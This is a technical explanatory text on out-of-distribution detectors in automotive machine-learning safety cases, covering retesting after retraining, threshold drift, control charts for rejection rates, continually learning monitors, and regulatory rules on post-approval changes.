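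- Tests in fog, snow and darkness, or a separate monitor for those conditions.
- A new analysis of the rule that an object once rejected stays rejected.
- Evidence that drivers brake in time when SMIRK silently does nothing. The 2021 AMLAS guidance asks developers to consider automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on an automatic system.

The assessor would also have to ask whether the shapes are inside or outside the ODD. The ODD permits no objects except a single pedestrian, but according to the data specification the shapes can still appear in the ODD. If they are inside, the main model should recognise that they are not pedestrians, and its 456 errors are its own failures. If they are outside, the detector's task is to recognise that the car has left its ODD.

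### Later safety cases

Paterson and colleagues describe how AMLAS has since been applied to other systems, including one that recommends drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis and one that raises alerts about wildfires. The published wildfire study contains a complete argument about two hazards much like SMIRK's, a missed emergency and a false report of one. Another system, which helps diagnose prostate cancer, is in clinical use. That use revealed a hazard the developers had not foreseen, and they reopened their hazard analysis. Paterson and colleagues do not mention an OoD detector in any of these accounts.

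The closest successor they cite is Denney and Pai's work on uncrewed aircraft that taxi automatically using neural networks. It derives quantities to monitor during operation and defines how the system recovers when one goes out of bounds, so that the safety case can track the system's actual performance. This addresses what happens after an alarm, which SMIRK's safety case largely leaves to the driver. According to Paterson and colleagues, it is still an open question how to develop monitors that keep the original evidence valid throughout a system's life.

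## What must be repeated when something changes?

A detector's test results apply to one combination of main model, detector, threshold, sensor and operational design domain (ODD). When engineers change any of these, they have to work out which results still hold. If the main model changes, more of the evidence usually remains valid for a separate detector than for a built-in one. In experiments on small images, detectors performed very differently on networks with almost the same accuracy, so unchanged accuracy does not justify reusing old detector results. The environment can also change while the system stays the same, and the detector's rejection rate reveals only some of these changes.

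### Change-impact analysis and regression testing

In conventional software, engineers start with a change-impact analysis, a search for everything a change could affect. Suppose they lower the rate limit on a car's steering command from 5 to 4 degrees per second. They follow the trace links from that requirement to one function and its tests. They also check what depends on the function, such as a lane-centring controller that might now turn too slowly in a bend.

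After the change, engineers test the new limit and repeat earlier tests to check that nothing else has broken. This repetition is called regression testing. If the full set of tests takes too long, they can run only the tests that use the changed code or anything that depends on it.

Selecting tests this way doesn't work for a neural network. Retraining changes nearly all the weights, and every input passes through most of them, so any output may be different. Engineers therefore have to repeat every test. This is usually quick, because a computer can process 10,000 labelled frames in minutes. New recordings, labels and hazard analyses take far more work, so the impact analysis should mainly establish whether the old test data are still valid.

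Regression reports should list results for individual inputs as well as totals, because the total can stay the same when the detector starts missing different inputs. For example, the old and new detectors may each miss 50 of 1,000 out-of-distribution frames, a miss rate of 5%, but the old misses may come from many conditions while the new ones may all show snow at night.

### Four changes and their evidence

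| Change | Evidence that survives | Results to recalculate on existing data | What may need new data or analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained main model | Hazard analysis, recordings, weather labels | Main-model errors, accepted errors and availability; all rates of a built-in detector | Detector training, if the main model's training data have changed |
| Retrained detector or new threshold | Tests of the main model alone | Misses, false alarms, accepted errors; response time if the detector's design has changed | Test inputs, if developers used the old ones to make the change |
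| New camera | Most of the hazard analysis, the test plan, checks that use other sensors | Results on old images, for comparison only | Images for training, setting the threshold and testing |
| Changed ODD | Recordings and detector scores | All rates, after relabelling | Hazard analysis, frequency of ODD exits, images from the new boundary |

A more accurate main model can make the system less safe. Suppose a separate detector accepts 9,350 of 10,000 frames inside the ODD, and the main model is wrong on 200 of the 10,000, 40 of which the detector accepts. The error rate among accepted outputs is 0.43%, within a limit of 0.5%. A retrained model is wrong on only 150 frames, but the detector accepts 60 of them. The error rate among accepted outputs rises to 0.64%, which exceeds the limit, although the detector hasn't changed.

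If engineers change only the threshold, they can recalculate every rate from stored scores without running either network. A stricter threshold rejects everything the previous one rejected, so the old upper bound on the miss rate still holds, but the false alarms must be checked again. With a looser threshold, the old bound on false alarms still holds and the miss rate must be checked again. The error rate among accepted outputs can move in either direction, so engineers always have to recalculate it.

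When the camera changes, the old images no longer represent what the detector will receive. Even a software update that alters exposure or noise reduction can have this effect. Engineers can mount the old and new cameras side by side and record the same drives to see how each score changes for the same scene. They still need enough drives to set a new threshold and test it.

Widening the ODD turns correct rejections into false alarms. Suppose a detector rejects 490 of 500 snowy frames while snow is outside the ODD. The engineers then retrain the main model for light snow. Light snow appears in 300 of the frames, and the detector rejects 291 of these. If the new model is right on all 300, the false alarm rate in light snow is 97%.

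Narrowing the ODD gives the main model less to do, but it changes the requirements on the detector. If engineers exclude night driving, the detector must start rejecting night-time frames that it learned to accept. A larger share of inputs also falls outside the ODD. In the lane-centring example, a rise in this share from 1% to 3% would cut the permitted miss rate from 0.10 to about 0.033.

The ODD can also change in practice without the engineers deciding to change it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the weather, vehicles and road layout differ.

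### Built-in and separate detectors

A built-in detector uses the main model's features, so retraining the model changes every score. If the detector is a box-abstraction monitor, engineers have to rebuild the boxes, because the old limits refer to features that may no longer exist. They then have to recheck the threshold and all the measured rates.

A separate detector that reads only the raw image still gives each image the same score after the main model is retrained. Its miss rate on snowy frames therefore stays the same, and engineers only have to compare its stored decisions with the new model's errors. However, if the new model has learned to handle snow, the unchanged detector will still reject snowy frames unnecessarily.

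An out-of-distribution detector may need retesting when the main model is retrained, even if the detector is a separate network. SMIRK's detector has its own weights, but it receives only the part of the image inside the main model's bounding box. A retrained main model would draw different boxes and report different objects, which would change the detector's inputs. SMIRK's engineers would then have to repeat all the detector's tests.

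### Detector performance as the main model trains

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) measured how detectors perform at different stages of the main model's training in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, for 300 epochs (complete passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each network three ways: plainly, with randomly altered images, and with altered images plus a varying learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

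Every ten epochs, they tested two detectors on photographs from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. One detector uses the network's highest output confidence. The other, OpenMax, compares the network's output with typical outputs for each class and estimates the probability that the image belongs to none of the classes. The table gives the results for the most accurate version from each training run.

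| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| VGG16, altered images and varying learning rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| DenseNet, altered images and varying learning rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 |

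AUROC mostly rose with accuracy, and the relationship was almost linear across all the saved versions. But the last change to VGG16's training raised its accuracy slightly and made both detectors worse, which a team that checked only accuracy would have missed.

The researchers also report that the most accurate versions had more misses. They attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a network adapts so closely to its training images that it becomes overconfident on unfamiliar ones. However, the reported miss rates are hard to use. The paper defines them at a threshold with a false alarm rate of 95%. The lowest reported miss rate is 55%, and a detector that missed 55% of foreign images at that threshold could not have an AUROC above 0.48. The reported AUROCs are all above 0.8, so either the definition or the numbers must be wrong.

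The extended study, by Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, covers four networks, with 21 saved versions of each. It adds two larger networks, the detector ODIN, and two more sets of foreign images, one of house numbers and one of random noise. The main findings were:

- Higher accuracy went with a higher AUROC on Tiny ImageNet. On house numbers, it raised only the worst results, and on noise there was no clear pattern.
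- Among versions whose accuracy differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, AUROC varied by up to 10% on Tiny ImageNet and up to 20% on house numbers.
- The confidence detector varied too, although it has no settings to tune. Poor tuning therefore cannot explain all of the variation.
- Among versions with more than 95% accuracy, the false alarm rate at 95% detection ranged from 45% to 72%.

The most striking failure was with VGG16 on random noise. For its most accurate version, the AUROC was 0.33 with the confidence detector and about 0.06 with the other two, so all three usually rated noise as more familiar than real photographs. Less-trained versions, with an accuracy of 85% to 92%, did not have this problem, so the further training that improved the classifier also made its detectors fail on noise.

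These studies probably exaggerate some effects of retraining. The comparison of near-equal accuracies mixes different networks and detectors, so a project that retrains the same network may find smaller changes. The images are also far simpler than road scenes. But AUROC cannot show whether a threshold set before retraining still works. Two versions can have the same AUROC even if every score has doubled, and the old threshold would then reject far too many inputs.

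The choice of target also affects whether a detector appears to improve. Henriksson and colleagues measured how many images a system could accept from an equal mixture of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. When the system had to match each network's original accuracy, the more accurate networks accepted fewer images because their target was stricter. They accepted more when the limit was fixed at 10% errors. A limit derived from a hazard stays fixed during retraining, so the second comparison is more useful for a safety case.

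These results are enough reason to repeat every test of a built-in detector after retraining, separately for each foreign condition. Good results on house numbers did not guarantee good results on noise, so a quick check on one condition cannot replace tests on the others.

### How a 5% false alarm rate drifts

A threshold gives the intended false alarm rate only while ordinary inputs resemble those that engineers used to set it. Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of foreign inputs have a mean of 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 1.645 then falsely flags 5% of ordinary inputs. The table shows what happens if a change in the environment or the camera shifts all the scores by the same amount.

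| Shift in all scores | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.6% | 19.6% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| +0.5 | 12.6% | 3.2% |
| +1 | 25.9% | 0.9% |

If a change raises the detector's anomaly scores, it causes extra false alarms, a nuisance that drivers will notice. Lower scores are more dangerous because the system seems to be working better. For example, a camera update that smooths the images may make them all easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, which lowers their scores. False alarms would fall by two thirds, but misses would more than double.

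The effect can be small in practice. Stocco and colleagues found that when conditions were unfamiliar but not bad enough to cause a failure, their driving monitor raised only slightly more false alarms than its threshold was set to allow.

### A control chart for the rejection rate

A control chart plots a measured rate over time, with limits that ordinary chance should rarely cross. For a normal rejection rate p and n independent inputs per day, the usual limits are

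$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If engineers take one random frame from each of 1,000 drives a day and the normal rate is 5%, the limits are about 2.9% and 7.1%. A shift that raises the rate to 12.6% would almost certainly show up on the first day. A rise to 6.5% would cross the upper limit on only about one day in four, so engineers might need several days to notice it. Chance alone would cause a false signal about once a year.

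The chart's centre line should come from a trial period, since real traffic also contains inputs that the detector rejects correctly. Engineers may also need separate charts for different regions and seasons, so that normal winter changes are not mistaken for a fault.

Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the gradual growth of plants around an agricultural robot, and recommend monitoring over several time spans. If engineers recalculate the centre line every month from the previous month's data, a gradual shift may never cross the limits, so they should keep the original centre line until they have investigated and approved a new one.

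A signal shows that something has changed but not what. The cause could be a dirty lens, cars entering a new city, or more unfamiliar objects on the road, so engineers have to look at the rejected frames to identify it. Hodge and colleagues also describe plotting image measures such as the Mahalanobis distance on the chart. This can reveal a shift before many scores cross the threshold.

### Looking for misses among accepted inputs

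The rejection rate says little about misses because foreign inputs are rare. Let q be the share of inputs outside the ODD, m the miss rate on them and f the false alarm rate on the rest. The rejection rate is then

$$r = q(1-m) + (1-q)f.$$

With q = 1%, m = 10% and f = 5%, the detector rejects 5.85% of inputs. If the miss rate m rises to 60%, the rejection rate falls only to 5.35%, which is well within the chart's limits even though the detector now misses six times as many foreign inputs.

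Engineers can find such a failure by sampling accepted inputs and having people label them. In a random sample of 3,000 accepted frames from different drives, they would expect about 3 frames from outside the ODD before the change and about 19 after it. The same labels show how often the main model is wrong on accepted frames. To estimate the miss rate, engineers also need a labeled sample of rejected frames to find out how many frames from outside the ODD the detector caught.

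They can reduce the labelling work by sampling more frames with scores just below the threshold, or from moments before the driver intervened. They must then record each frame's probability of being sampled and weight the results accordingly. The sample should also include frames with very low scores, because a detector can give an out-of-distribution object a very low score.

### Detectors that keep learning

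Retraining can correct drift, and an autoencoder can be trained on unlabelled images. In *Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously*, Stocco and Tonella (2020) therefore propose retraining a driving monitor on data the car collects. When the monitor raises an alarm but the car is driving well, their framework treats the alarm as probably false and adds the frame to the training data.

In *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Tonella (2021) tested this idea on three simulated tracks. They trained the monitors on driving in sunshine and used rain as the unfamiliar condition. They judged driving quality by the car's distance from the middle of the road or by the steering network's uncertainty. During retraining, they gave more weight to frames that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

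After retraining, the average number of likely false alarms on a sunny track fell from 149 to 3 in the best configuration. The share of failures in rain that the monitor predicted three seconds ahead rose from 73% to 91%. But on one track, the share of failures that a smaller autoencoder predicted fell from 36% to 28%.

These results use the threshold set before retraining, but the proposed framework calculates a new one. If engineers set the new threshold for 5% false alarms again, the false alarm rate should return to about 5%, because the method chooses the threshold to give that rate. The monitor might then catch more failures, but the reported results don't measure the complete framework's performance.

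The rule for selecting frames poses a more serious danger, because the main model can be confidently wrong and the car can stay in the middle of the road by luck. Suppose fog hides a stationary vehicle in the next lane. The monitor correctly raises an alarm, but the car drives past without trouble, so the framework labels the alarm as false. After enough such drives, the monitor learns to accept fog and raises no alarm when the hidden vehicle is in the car's own lane.

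Stocco and Tonella recognise that a monitor which adapts too well to hazardous scenes could miss true alarms. They say that if the car repeatedly violates its safety rules, engineers should shut down the main system and retrain it offline instead of adapting the monitor. This helps after visible failures but not after unnoticed near misses.

Retraining can also make the monitor worse on inputs it used to handle well, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Stocco and Tonella measured it by how much the reconstruction error changed on ordinary frames that the monitor had reconstructed well before retraining. The error changed less with their weighted method than with an earlier method that duplicated the likely false alarms. But the measure covers only ordinary frames, so it doesn't test whether the monitor still rejects dangerous ones. Stocco and Tonella list regression testing of the retrained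 monitor as an open challenge.

One safeguard is to test each new detector on a fixed set of hazardous inputs that are never used for training. The new detector would replace the old one only if it met its miss-rate limit for every condition in this set. Before the replacement, engineers could run the two in parallel, without letting the new one control anything, and examine every input on which they disagree. They should also keep the old version so that they can restore it.

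Another option is to let a person decide when to retrain. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) applies this to the software services of connected vehicles. It reports that the F1 score, which combines misses and wrong alarms, fell from 0.69 to 0.52 after a real software update. When the operator retrained the detector, the score rose to 0.65 on the new data and stayed at 0.69 on the old. The recovery is encouraging, but an F1 score can rise even when misses increase, if wrong alarms fall enough.

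### Changes after approval

Regulators have traditionally reviewed significant changes one at a time, which works badly for a detector that engineers retrain every month. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan for a medical device, a power Congress gave it in December 2022 in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan follow the normal rules.

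The FDA's guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **A description of the changes.** For a detector in a scanner, this might be retraining on images from additional models of the same type of scanner.
- **A modification protocol.** It sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release the new version, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
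- **An impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might affect one another.

Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the first assessment do not count as substantial. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval rules.

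For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. Before each update, they must assess whether it affects a system with type approval, the official permission to sell that type of vehicle. If the update could affect compliance, they must involve the approval authority. The size of an update is a poor guide to whether it needs review, because a very small file containing a new detector threshold can change how often a car brakes.
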